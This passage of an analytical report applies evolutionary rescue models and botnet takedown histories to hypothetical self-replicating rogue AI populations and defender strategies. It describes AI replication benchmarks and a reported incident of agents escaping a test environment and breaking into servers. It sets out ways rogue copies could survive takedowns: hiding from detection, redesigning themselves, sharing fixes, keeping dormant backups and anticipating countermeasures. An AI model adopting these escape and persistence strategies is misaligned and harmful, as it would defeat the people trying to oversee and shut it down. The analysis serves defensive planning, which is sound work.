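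The abandoned machines still posed a risk, because a computer that one attacker can infect is often vulnerable to others. Asghari and colleagues found that about 15% of the addresses infected with a newer botnet, GameOver Zeus, also appeared in Conficker's records. When they compared the two sets of addresses day by day, the overlap was 6%.

### Emotet and Qakbot: removing the copies

Emotet began in 2014 as malware for stealing bank details and grew into a service that gave other criminals access to infected computers. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports more than 1.6 million infected computers over nine and a half months, so fewer were probably infected at any one time.

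In January 2021, police took over Emotet's network of several hundred servers and redirected the infected machines to police servers (Eurojust, *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). They also raided homes in Ukraine, and Data Center Knowledge's *Prolific Botnet Is Disrupted by Six-Nation Enforcement Team* reports the arrest of several people who allegedly ran the infrastructure. That April, police used their control of the network to delete Emotet from the machines that were still connected.

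But Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months after the takedown. Another botnet, TrickBot, installed the new version on computers it already controlled, so Emotet's operators didn't need their old machines. TrickBot's operators had been customers of Emotet, and TrickBot had survived attempts by Microsoft and US Cyber Command to disrupt it.

The new version encrypted its communications differently. The old one could already vary its code automatically, which made it harder for antivirus software to recognise, but this did not help once police controlled the servers. To recover, people had to set up new servers and release a version that would connect to them.

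Rebuilding was also affordable. Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) quotes the UK's National Crime Agency, which found that the group had moved $10.5 million through one virtual currency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure over the same period. Replacing that infrastructure would have cost about 5% of the money moved through the platform.

In August 2023, the FBI went further against Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, by redirecting the infected machines to its own servers and having them download a program that uninstalled the malware. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced the seizure of about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. That was about 15% of the roughly $58 million that, according to Courthouse News, Qakbot's administrators had received from ransom payments between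 October 2021 and April 2023.

Officials announced no arrests in the operation. In 2025, US prosecutors charged Qakbot's alleged leader and said that he and his associates had continued to attack companies by other methods. If that is true, removing the copies of Qakbot ended one version of the business but did not stop its operators.

### DanaBot and Lumma: the 2025 takedowns

DanaBot, which first appeared in 2018, was among the targets of Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, in May 2025. The operation removed 300 servers and 650 domain names, according to the security company ZeroFox. In November, researchers found a new version, number 669, along with working control servers and cryptocurrency wallets. Paganini (2025), in *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption*, describes this as a return after six months.

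ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) explains that DanaBot's operators had rebuilt its control system and were running part of it through an anonymity network. This made the servers harder to locate and seize. The reports show that the operators were active again but include no count of infected machines, so DanaBot may have been much smaller than before.

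A separate operation that month hit Lumma, a password-stealing program that its developers rented to other criminals. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* reports over 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months before the takedown. Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 domain names, and the US Justice Department seized the central control system. According to Nextgov's *US, international and industry partners topple infrastructure of popular info-stealer malware* (2025), Microsoft said the aim was to slow the operators down. Lumma's developers remained free, and the program was active again within weeks.

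Such recoveries are common. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites research on many takedowns, most of which had little effect after six weeks. It also warns that operators who escape prosecution may rebuild a botnet to be harder to take down. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), which examines police action against services that overload websites for a fee, finds that the relief is often temporary because operators can set up new domain names and hosting within hours or days. But it also finds that people had come to see these services as riskier and that their popularity had declined, so repeated takedowns may still reduce demand.

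### Mozi: a botnet that survives without designers

The Mozi botnet appeared in 2019 and infected routers, video recorders and other internet-connected devices. Each infected device stored a copy of the malware and passed it on directly, so there was no central server to seize. In 2023, someone sent an update through the botnet that shut down the malware and replaced it. Researchers suspect either Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities.

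Infected hosts remained after this, though many people considered Mozi dead. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored the botnet for ten months in 2025 and found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. An earlier study found about 17,000 a day in 2022, but different methods could account for some or all of the decline.

Half of the Mozi infections that Mohammed and colleagues tracked lasted less than about 10 hours, yet the total number of infections stayed fairly stable. Each infection therefore led to about one new infection on average, an absolute fitness of about 1. Some of the new infections were probably reinfections of the same devices. Mozi also spread to new places. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014.

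Nobody appears to be developing Mozi still. Mohammed and colleagues found five variants in circulation and saw no new ones appear during their study, and the most recent security flaw Mozi exploits dates from 2022. It survives because enough vulnerable devices remain, and people may still be connecting more old ones. If owners replaced or fixed these devices, Mozi could not switch to a newer flaw unless someone redesigned it.

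### Did recovery depend on the copies or the designers?

In the yeast section's formula, a smaller population is less likely to be rescued because it produces fewer mutants. Removing infected machines doesn't reduce the chance of a new botnet version in the same way, because the people who write it work elsewhere. The number of infected machines can follow the same U-shaped curve as the yeast population, but it can also recover from zero.

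| Botnet | Infected machines after the takedown | Designers or operators | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | Most remained | Still active | Authors regained control in about two weeks |
| Conficker | Millions | Stopped releasing versions in 2009 | Slow decline |
| Emotet | Mostly cleaned or cut off | Enough remained to rebuild it | New version after ten months |
| Qakbot | Many cleaned | Allegedly still active | Attacks by other methods |
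| DanaBot | Unknown | Still active | New version after six months |
| Mozi | Thousands a day | No sign of them | Old versions keep spreading |

Emotet returned and Conficker did not, even though Conficker had many more surviving machines. This supports the claim that the designers and their resources, including money, code and other criminals willing to help, mattered more than the number of surviving machines. Surviving machines probably still affect the speed of recovery, since Srizbi's operators regained control of theirs in only two weeks, while Emotet and DanaBot took months to reappear.

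Six cases can't establish a general rule, and the reasoning is partly circular. We know Emotet's remaining operators could rebuild it mainly because they did, and we infer that Conficker's authors had given up mainly because no new version appeared. The arrests in Ukraine show how hard it is to judge in advance whether operators can and will rebuild. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator quoted by Lyngaas in CyberScoop, said at the time that success often depends on detaining "the main individuals" for a longer period. The Emotet raid evidently left enough people free to rebuild the botnet.

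Removing a botnet's copies stops the harm for a while, but its designers can start again with what they have learned from the takedown. If the designers are removed instead, the botnet loses its source of new variants and defenders no longer have to worry that it will adapt to their next measure, although it can keep spreading for years, as Mozi has.

The designers in all these cases were people, far fewer than the infected machines. Police could in principle stop the redesign by arresting this small group, even if they never found every copy. Arrests would no longer be enough if each copy could write new versions itself, which a later section examines for AI agents.

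## Self-copying AI under defender pressure: what the models predict

As of December 2026, nobody has reported a self-sustaining rogue AI population, so there is no field record like the ones for killifish or botnets. Any prediction about how such a population would respond to defenders is inferred from the biological models, and is no more reliable than the analogy between copies of software and living things.

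### How close AI is to copying itself

*RepliBench* (2025) uses 86 tasks to test AI agents on four parts of replication: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), getting a copy running on another computer and keeping it running. None of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At the hardest setting, that fell to 9 groups. Models could rent cloud computers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that lasted.

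The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that an agent that succeeds at the individual steps of replication may still fail to complete the whole process. If replication takes six steps in a row and an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes all six only about 26% of the time.

In 2026, researchers showed in the laboratory that AI models can break into deliberately vulnerable computers and set up working copies of themselves there (Min, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). That October, the AI company Anthropic published its own experiments. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that small models could do many of the steps of spreading across household devices but struggled to complete the sequence. Stronger models completed it in a test network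 where the researchers had removed some security steps. Anthropic expected small models to be able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility worth considering but said nobody knows how likely it is.

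The closest real incident was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which he considers still hypothetical. Criminals also run software that finds and exploits security flaws by itself (TechRadar, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*), but it has human operators and is not a self-sustaining population. In November, TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* still described AI worms as experiments.

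At least one forecaster expected much more self-copying by now. Ånestrand (2025) wrote a "rogue replication" branch of *AI 2027*, another group's scenario of rapid AI progress. In this branch, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open-source model, and number about 100,000 by November. About 70% of them try to earn money, 20% wage cyberwar, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. A few hidden copies could exist today, but a population of that size, with thousands of members attacking power grids and ports, would be hard to miss. The forecast was too early, but that is only weak evidence about whether the scenario will happen later.

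### Copies, takedowns and heritable differences

The table matches the terms of the rescue models to a rogue AI population. The judgements of fit are inferences.

| Term in the models | AI counterpart | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One running copy | Good | Each copy can make more copies |
| Death | Takedown | Good | A copy that defenders have shut down stops copying |
| Absolute fitness | New copies that each copy establishes before its takedown | Good | Below 1, the population shrinks |
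| Heritable variation in weights | Different models, or retrained versions of one | Good | New copies receive the same weights |
| Heritable variation in software and strategy | Different tools, instructions and notes | Poor | Copies pass these on, but can also rewrite them on purpose or swap them |
| Moving optimum | Rising defence | Poor | Defences often change in jumps, and defenders react to what the copies do |

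Even where the biological models fit self-copying AI well, there are exceptions. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic ran one model across 15 cheap, linked TV boxes. If a self-copying AI ran this way, defenders who counted each infected box as a copy would overestimate the number of copies fifteenfold. A takedown is also less final than a death if a stored backup can restart.

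Notes, for example, let copies inherit information without any change in weights. According to 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, new copies' success rate on test tasks rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when Anthropic gave them records of what earlier copies had done. If each copy had two chances to copy itself before its takedown and succeeded at those rates, its absolute fitness would rise from 0.9 to between 1.2 and 1.7, and a shrinking population would start to grow.

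The moving-optimum model fits one trait of self-copying AI, its caution, reasonably well. Anthropic found that AI worms have to trade stealth against speed, since moving large files between machines leaves traces that defenders can spot. A reckless copy soon gets caught and an overcautious one hardly multiplies, so the best level of caution lies in between, and it rises as detection improves. The model doesn't fit software patches at all, because a patch either closes a route or leaves it open.

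### Steady pressure on near-identical copies

We can treat caution as a trait on a fixed scale, with the same fitness width (V = 25) and maximum growth rate (0.5 per generation) as in the worked example on warming climates. With a genetic variance of 0.3, the formula from that section gives a critical rate of 0.06 units per generation. Exact copies of one model barely differ in anything they pass on. If their variance is 0.003, the critical rate falls to 0.0006, and if they have no variance, the critical rate is zero.

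A critical rate of zero means that any endless increase in defence will eventually wipe out the population, though this may take a long time. If the optimum moves by 0.01 per generation, near-identical copies take about 500 generations to fall 5 units behind, when their population starts to shrink. At one generation a day, that is more than 16 months. If defenders stop after moving the optimum 4 units, the population keeps growing at a rate of 0.18.

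Plasticity could make the population last much longer. If every copy can offset 80% of each increase by adjusting its behaviour, the population lasts about 2,500 generations, or nearly seven years, without any heritable change. AI agents are presumably much more plastic than great tits, so low heritable variation protects defenders less than the critical rate suggests.

A rogue population might have plenty of standing variation rather than consist of near-identical copies. In Ånestrand's scenario, many people launch their own agents with different instructions, and new models keep joining the population.

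### A sudden strike on 10,000 copies

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that defenders hit 10,000 copies (N0) with a measure that makes them decline by 10% a day (r = 0.1). Each copy still makes one new copy a day, but takedowns outpace the copying. One copying event in a million (u) produces a variant that withstands the measure and grows by 5% a day (s = 0.05).

The population makes about 100,000 more copies before it dies out, including 0.1 resistant variants on average. Each variant has about a 10% chance of establishing, so the rescue formula from the yeast section gives about a 1% chance of rescue. Defenders would have to keep up the pressure for about three months, because 10,000 copies take that long to fall below one at this rate.

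The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The decline is 20% a day | 0.5% |
| 100,000 copies at the start | 10% |
| 1 million copies at the start | 63% |
| Ten copies are already resistant | 64% |
| One copying event in 10,000 produces a resistant variant | 63% |

The population sizes in the third and fourth rows are Ånestrand's figures for November 2026 and early 2027. In this model, a strike that is almost certain to work against a young population would probably fail a few months later.

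The reassuring 1% depends on u, which nobody has measured for AI agents. A value of one in a million would be typical of rare copying errors, but Anthropic's result with inherited records suggests that useful changes could be far more common when copies learn from one another. Agents that design their own variants may have no fixed u at all, a problem discussed in the next section.

### The speed of escalation

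Lindsey and colleagues found that bacteria were more likely to survive a high antibiotic dose if the dose rose slowly, partly because each intermediate dose favoured mutations that later mutations built on. Rogue copies should likewise be more likely to survive defences that escalate slowly if partial defences leave some variants able to grow, changes that help against a weak defence also help against a stronger one, and the escalation stops at a level that some reachable variant can survive.

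For example, suppose copies need one change to get past measure A and another to get past measure B, and each change occurs once in 10,000 copying events. Having only one change doesn't help against both measures together. If defenders start both measures at once, and a population of 10,000 copies declines by 10% a day, a copy with both changes will appear in only about one in 50 such attempts. But if defenders use A alone until it stops working, the survivors have the first change and may have regrown to 10,000. About one of them a day then gains the second change before defenders start B.

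Holding back until everything is ready, as this seems to favour, gives the population time to grow, a drawback that antibiotic experiments don't have. Anthropic expected early replicators to be slow, "with a doubling time of days", according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* in Tom's Guide. A population that doubles every five days grows 64-fold in a month. In the strike example, a month's delay would take the population from 10,000 to 640,000 copies and the chance of rescue from 1% to 47%. Unprepared defenders may therefore do better to strike at once with what they have. The advice against slow escalation is mostly a reason to prepare before any self-copying AI appears.

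### A second strike, soon after the first

If ten of the 10,000 copies resist the first measure and grow by 5% a day while the rest decline by 10%, the population reaches its low point after about 51 days, at roughly 190 copies, two thirds of them resistant. After 138 days, the population is back to 10,000, and the first measure is useless because almost all the copies resist it.

Going by the cancer models, defenders should strike again near the low point, using a different measure, and err slightly late if the timing is uncertain. In this example, they have about seven weeks to prepare the second measure, which is not long if it requires new software, court orders or an agreement between countries. They would also have to recognise the low point as it happened.

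The main premise is that surviving the first strike doesn't help a copy survive the second. This could hold if one strike cuts off the money that copies use to rent computers and the other removes copies from hijacked devices, since a copy could depend on one source of computing power and not the other. But a copy that is good at staying hidden may survive both, like a tumour cell that pumps every drug back out. If such copies are common at the start, the timing of the strikes hardly matters.

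### Removing every refuge at once

Suppose one country cuts the number of rogue copies on its networks by 10% each day, but 50 more arrive daily from a country that does nothing. The number settles at about 500. These make 500 new copies a day, so after 200 days they have produced as many chances for a resistant variant to appear as a population of 10,000 would while dying out with no arrivals. Acting in both countries at once stops the arrivals.

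Being a low priority for defenders can serve as a refuge, just as a place can. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments concentrate on the most destructive rogue AIs, but never get rid of them because others keep turning destructive. Companies that rent out computing power can also shelter copies. One provider in the scenario notices that an advanced AI is running on its machines and sells access to it instead of telling the authorities.

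The prediction assumes that copies or their methods can move between the refuge and the places under attack, and that unadapted copies from the refuge don't crowd out adapted ones. In some of Uecker and colleagues' examples with strong crowding, a staggered decline was worse for the population than a simultaneous one. The same could happen to rogue copies that compete for the same few vulnerable devices, but nobody knows how strongly they would compete.

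### What defenders can't see

A falling count is even harder to interpret for AI than for animals. A biologist can usually catch a resistant beetle as easily as any other, but an AI copy may survive takedowns because defenders can't find it. The count would then miss the copies most likely to survive.

If the ten resistant copies in the previous example are also invisible, defenders will see only about 25 copies on day 60, down from 10,000, while about 200 hidden copies are still multiplying. A few weeks later the visible count reaches zero. To judge whether they are succeeding, defenders would need a measure that doesn't depend on their usual detection method, such as unexplained use of computing power or stolen credentials that are still active. They would also need to capture some late survivors and find out why they survived.

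### When containment is enough

Tom's Guide quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to spread through but also to prepare for replicators that "are here to stay". That may turn out to be realistic, but the rescue models add the condition that a contained population must not be able to improve much.

If defenders hold the population in the strike example at 10,000 copies for a year, there are 3.65 million copying events instead of 100,000. If each resistant variant still has a 10% chance of establishing, the chance that at least one does is about 31%, compared with 1% for the strike. After two years, it is about 52%. Doctors accept a similar risk in adaptive therapy because sensitive cells compete with resistant ones and hold them back, but defenders don't get that benefit if the AI copies don't compete.

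Containment therefore suits a population like the Mozi botnet, whose variants stopped changing once its designers were gone. It is much less suitable for agents that exchange notes or get new models from outside. Low harm today is not enough reason to choose containment.

### Does imperfect control select for escape?

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI systems may soon evolve in the full Darwinian sense. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which open environments do the selecting. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape. They conclude that humans must have complete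 control over AI reproduction.

The claim about selection is sound if copies differ in heritable ways that affect escape. But it concerns relative fitness, and survival depends on absolute fitness. Suppose each copy makes five attempts to copy itself before its takedown. If defenders block 90% of the attempts by ordinary copies and 82% of those by an evasive type, an ordinary copy leaves 0.5 new copies on average and an evasive one leaves 0.9. If the evasive type starts as 1% of a population of 10,000, it makes up 78% after ten generations, but only about 45 copies are left. Selection favours the evasive type throughout, but the population still dies out because even evasive copies leave fewer than one new copy each on average.

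Control of a hunted population thus doesn't have to be perfect. Smallpox died out even though vaccination never reached everyone. But defenders do have to keep every heritable variant that can arise below an absolute fitness of 1. If each copy makes five attempts to copy itself, they have to block more than 80% of those attempts. If it makes 100, they have to block more than 99%, which in practice may be close to the perfection that Müller and colleagues demand.

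Müller and colleagues' argument is stronger for the AI systems that people breed on purpose. Companies keep making those however prone they are to escape, so the population doesn't die out and selection can continue indefinitely. The researchers also point out that farm animal breeders mostly selected for traits such as size or yield, which didn't affect their control of the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may itself erode control. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that Müller and colleagues consider catastrophe less likely while people keep the kind of control that breeders have.

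Critics doubt that AI is near the point where any of this applies. *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, a post on the blog prior probability, points to Maarten Boudry's July 2026 reply in PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". The disagreement is narrower than the titles imply. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) agrees with Müller and colleagues that the debate needs more evolutionary thinking and focuses too much on human-level intelligence. Both sides could accept the calculation above and still disagree about whether today's systems have enough heritable variation, or enough freedom to reproduce, for it to matter.

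### What governments could actually do

In the models, pressure works best when it is fast, sustained and of more than one kind at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways the United States might attack a globally distributed rogue AI alone and at short notice. He assessed their feasibility and the damage they would cause, so comparing them with the rescue models is a further inference.

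The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The detonations could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere would need time to recover between them. Buildings also shield the electronics inside them. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the pulse's field to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be among the better-protected places.

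Whether a copy survived a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would depend mostly on where it was running, so the pulse might select only weakly for heritable resistance. But the survivors wouldn't need to adapt to the pulse, because it would be over in moments. If 10 of 10,000 copies survived and kept doubling every five days, they would be back to 10,000 in 50 days. Damaged power grids would probably slow them down, but would also severely hamper the people trying to stop them. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

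Shutting down the internet would be closer to cutting the links between yeast populations. It could stop copies from spreading and coordinating, but it wouldn't remove those already running. Vermeer expects that the internet's redundancy would prevent a complete shutdown and that the attempt would severely disrupt essential services. His third option, specialised AI that hunts the rogue copies, is more targeted and could in principle keep up the pressure, but it is speculative, and that AI might itself get out of control. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that planning has to come before a crisis, and that prevention matters most.

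*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also describes a RAND exercise that shows how hard it would be to act quickly. Four groups that included current and former US officials played the president's senior security advisers after a simulated cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was responsible. The players wanted to prepare for conflict, including around Taiwan, if it was China, but to work with China at once to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. They could not do both, and the scenario revealed the cause only a week later. A population that doubles every five days would have grown 2.6-fold in that week.

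People could plausibly mistake technical faults for the actions of a rogue AI. When outages hit Microsoft, US air traffic and a large bank in November 2026, the homeland security secretary passed on speculation that a superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed to technical faults instead, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

Players thought some steps were worth taking whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted to shut down particular systems instead of all of them, but thought the government had little ability to do so and would need help from manufacturers, some of them abroad. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. These are opinions from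 two-hour exercises, and only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and that governments coordinate across borders. Vermeer left local measures out of his comparison because he wanted options with global reach, but he considers local measures likely to be critical to any overall strategy. Splitting up networks and cutting power to individual data centres are much less destructive than nuclear detonations, and defenders could repeat them or keep them in place for months, which is about how long the pressure has to last in the strike example.

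## AI agents that design their own variants: where the models fail

The strike on 10,000 copies in the previous section had only a 1% chance of failing, because a useful change had to appear by accident before the population died out. An AI agent that can write software might instead work out why defenders keep finding its copies, and change them. Emotet and DanaBot also recovered through redesign, but people outside the botnets redesigned them, whereas every copy in a rogue AI population could be a designer.

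This breaks several assumptions of the rescue models.

| Assumption | What may happen with AI agents | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Variation is blind | Agents look for changes that solve their current problem | Useful changes can be far more common than copying errors |
| The supply of variants scales with population size | A few remaining copies keep designing | Shrinking the population does less to prevent rescue |
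| Traits pass only from parent to copy | Agents send solutions to copies that already exist | A solution spreads without its first carrier having to multiply |
| The environment does not respond | Defenders react to agents, and agents prepare for defenders | The outcome depends on which side responds faster |
| Individuals die independently | Copies share the same flaws, or leave backups | The population can vanish at once, or return after it seems to have vanished |

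These assumptions are only approximations in biology too. Bacteria share genes, seeds lie dormant in the soil, and farmers change pesticides when pests adapt. But AI agents could depart from all five at once, and much further than organisms do.

### Directed search compared with natural selection

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much faster a population adapts when its members can search for improvements. In every generation, each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds. At first, action A succeeds 40% of the time, and a lineage grows fastest in the long run if 40% of its members choose it. The environment then changes so that A succeeds 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best behaviour.

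In what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, behaviours stay fixed, and the population adapts only as the adapted lineage spreads. In the Lamarckian version, the other individuals also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing the improvement on. In the agent-directed version, they also try a random variant each generation, which closes up to half of the gap before they learn. The population took about 145 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth under Darwinian evolution, 22 under Lamarckian and 6.2 under agent-directed.

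Such differences could decide whether a shrinking population survives. If a population of 10,000 declined by 10% per generation until it adapted, about 5,200 individuals would be left if adaptation took 6.2 generations, 985 if it took 22, and none if it took 145.

Standing variation also matters much less when populations learn or search. A Darwinian population takes longer to adapt if the adapted lineage is rarer at the start, and it never adapts if that lineage is absent, because the model leaves out mutation. Populations that learn or search adapt in a limited time even when the lineage is absent.

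Lo and Zhao measured the speed of adaptation in populations that can't die out. They also assumed that every variant is an improvement, which makes search look more effective than it would be for an agent whose variants are often worse.

### Adding design to the rescue formula

A second term can bring redesign into the rescue formula from the yeast section:

P = 1 − exp(−[2 × N0 × u × s / r + d × T])

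The first term is the expected number of established lines that come from accidental changes. In the second term, d is the rate per day, across the whole population, of redesigns that lead to a lasting, growing line. T is the time the population takes to die out, about ln(N0) / r.

In the strike example, N0 is 10,000, u is one in a million, s is 0.05 and r is 0.1 a day. The first term is 0.01, and T is about 92 days. If agents produce one successful redesign every 100 days on average (d = 0.01), the second term is 0.92, and the chance of rescue rises from 1% to about 61%.

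Defenders can reduce this chance by acting faster. At a decline rate of 1 a day, which removes about 63% of the copies daily, the population lasts about nine days, and the chance of rescue is about 9%. Removing 90% of the copies before the strike helps much less, because the remaining 1,000 copies still take 69 days to die out at the original rate. The chance of rescue is then about 50%. Without redesign, either change would have reduced the chance to a tenth of its original value.

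Speed therefore matters more than the number of copies removed, as long as d stays constant. But all these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured d. A constant d means that the last surviving copy designs variants as productively as the original 10,000 did together. This is plausible for a botnet with human designers, but much less so for agents that lose computing power with every takedown.

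### When redesign depends on computing power

The next table shows the chance of rescue under different assumptions about how d changes as copies disappear. In every row with redesign, d is 0.01 when there are 10,000 copies.

| How the redesign rate changes | Original strike | Decline ten times as fast | 90% of copies removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 61% | 9% | 50% |
| Falls with the logarithm of the number of copies | 38% | 5% | 23% |
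| Stays constant, but drops to zero below 1,000 copies | 21% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Falls in proportion to the number of copies | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| No redesign at all | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the redesign rate falls in proportion to the number of copies, redesign behaves like a higher mutation rate, and removing copies works as well as speed. If redesign requires a minimum amount of computing power, removing copies first works better. The advice to put speed first therefore depends on the assumption that a few copies can design variants nearly as well as many can.

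Lo and Zhao's model gives some support to that assumption, because searching harder has diminishing returns in the model. Cutting the variants per generation from ten to one lengthened adaptation only from 3.9 to 6.2 generations. To test the assumption on real agents, researchers could give agents in a closed network different amounts of computing power, block a method they rely on, and record how long they take to find another.

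Agents also need time to write, test and distribute a new version. If this takes at least ten days, a strike with a decline rate of 1 a day is over before the first new version is ready, and the chance of rescue falls from 9% to 0.1%. The same delay lowers the chance of rescue in the original strike only from 61% to 56%.

Agents may also run out of good ideas. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most systems that improve themselves without human help soon stop making progress. If d halves every 30 days, the chance of rescue in the original strike falls to 32%. In the faster strike it falls only slightly, to 8%, because that strike ends before the slowdown matters.

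### Sharing solutions

In the rescue models, a resistant mutant has to multiply, and in the strike example about nine in ten mutant lines die out by chance. An agent that finds a solution could instead send it to the other copies.

On day 30 of the original strike, about 500 copies are left. If one of them works out how to avoid detection and the rest adopt its method within a day, all 500 start growing, and bad luck is very unlikely to wipe them all out. A single mutant's descendants would take about 11 weeks to reach 500, even if they survived.

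Sharing helps even if every solution arises by accident. If sharing makes a rescuing variant almost certain to establish, the 1% chance in the strike example rises to almost 10%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had traded messages and files during July's attack on Hugging Face. According to an article in Stuff, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that a language model could go further by predicting what functions it needs to survive and replicate, then finding code that provides them and adding it to itself. The article compares this to bacteria picking up genes from one another.

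Defenders can also use a shared channel, as police did when they deleted Emotet through the botnet's own connections. Agents that accept solutions from one another might accept a harmful one sent by defenders, unless they can check who sent it or test it safely first.

### Dormant backups

A rogue AI population could also survive as stored files. Defenders may not know how many backups exist, much as a survey of living plants misses the seeds in the soil. But restarting a backup can't by itself save the population if the defences that defeated that version are still in place.

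If those defences have lapsed, a single restarted copy could rebuild the population. Even under continued pressure, restarts can give the remaining agents more time to redesign themselves. If d stays at 0.01, keeping some copies running for a year instead of 92 days raises the chance of rescue from 61% to 97%. But a backup stays inert until something restarts it, such as a running copy, a timer or a person.

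Backups also weaken the two-strike strategy from cancer therapy, in which the first treatment has to remove the cells that resist only the second. A stored copy that resists only the second measure can survive the first while dormant, then restart when defenders switch to the second. Defenders would have to keep the first measure in place or find the backups.

### Shared flaws

Rescue models usually ignore the risk that near-identical copies will all die from the same cause. Suppose a measure leaves each of 10,000 copies with a 1% chance of survival. If their fates are independent, about 100 survive, and it's practically impossible for all of them to die. If the copies are so alike that they all survive or all die, there is a 99% chance that none survive.

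Now suppose that all the copies run the same software, and there is a 99% chance that the measure exploits a flaw in it, so that either every copy dies or none does. The average number of survivors is still 100, but the population dies out 99 times in 100. A shared flaw can therefore give defenders a good chance of eliminating every copy, which they would not have against 10,000 independent targets.

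Agents could reduce this risk by deliberately making their versions different. With ten versions, each with an independent 1% chance of lacking the flaw, the chance that at least one survives is about 10%. But diversity makes fixes harder to share, since a fix written for one version may not work on another. A population may therefore face a tradeoff between surviving an unexpected problem and recovering quickly from a familiar one.

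### Preparing for the next countermeasure

Natural selection favours traits that help under present conditions, so a population is ready for a new threat only by luck. But AI agents could prepare for a measure that defenders haven't used yet. In the strike example, ten copies prepared for the right measure would raise the chance of rescue from 1% to 64%, even if no agent redesigned anything afterwards.

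Agents that prepare for the wrong defensive measure can waste their effort. Lo and Zhao also modelled agents that judge their variants against a mistaken target. These agents approached the wrong behaviour as fast as they would have approached the right one, and searching more only got them there sooner. The population still recovered, because a lineage that already had the right behaviour outgrew the others. But if the mistake was small, recovery could take a very long time, which a population under attack may not have. Defenders would therefore benefit from hiding how they detect copies, so that agents can't test new versions against the real defences.

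The moving-optimum model also ignores how defenders respond to agents. In a simple version of this contest, the population grows by 5% a day after each redesign until defenders find a countermeasure, then shrinks by 10% a day until the next redesign. To maintain its size, it has to grow for about twice as long as it shrinks. If agents take ten days after each countermeasure to find a redesign, defenders have to counter that redesign within about 20 days to make the population decline.

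Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, expects an arms race of this kind if self-copying AI ever spreads in the wild. He thinks such AI would probably be very hard to eradicate, but compares it to computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades without permanently defeating them. People redesign those viruses, so the record is weaker evidence that defenders could contain agents that might redesign themselves in days, although Boudry also expects defenders to have AI.

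### Why an agent might not redesign itself

An agent may have a reason to avoid some changes, such as retraining its own weights, because its successor may pursue different goals. That could be as bad for the original goals as a takedown. The agent would also find it hard to check whether its successor's goals had changed. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people can judge increasingly complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which limits how well tests can reveal rare catastrophic failures. An agent testing its successor could face the same limit.

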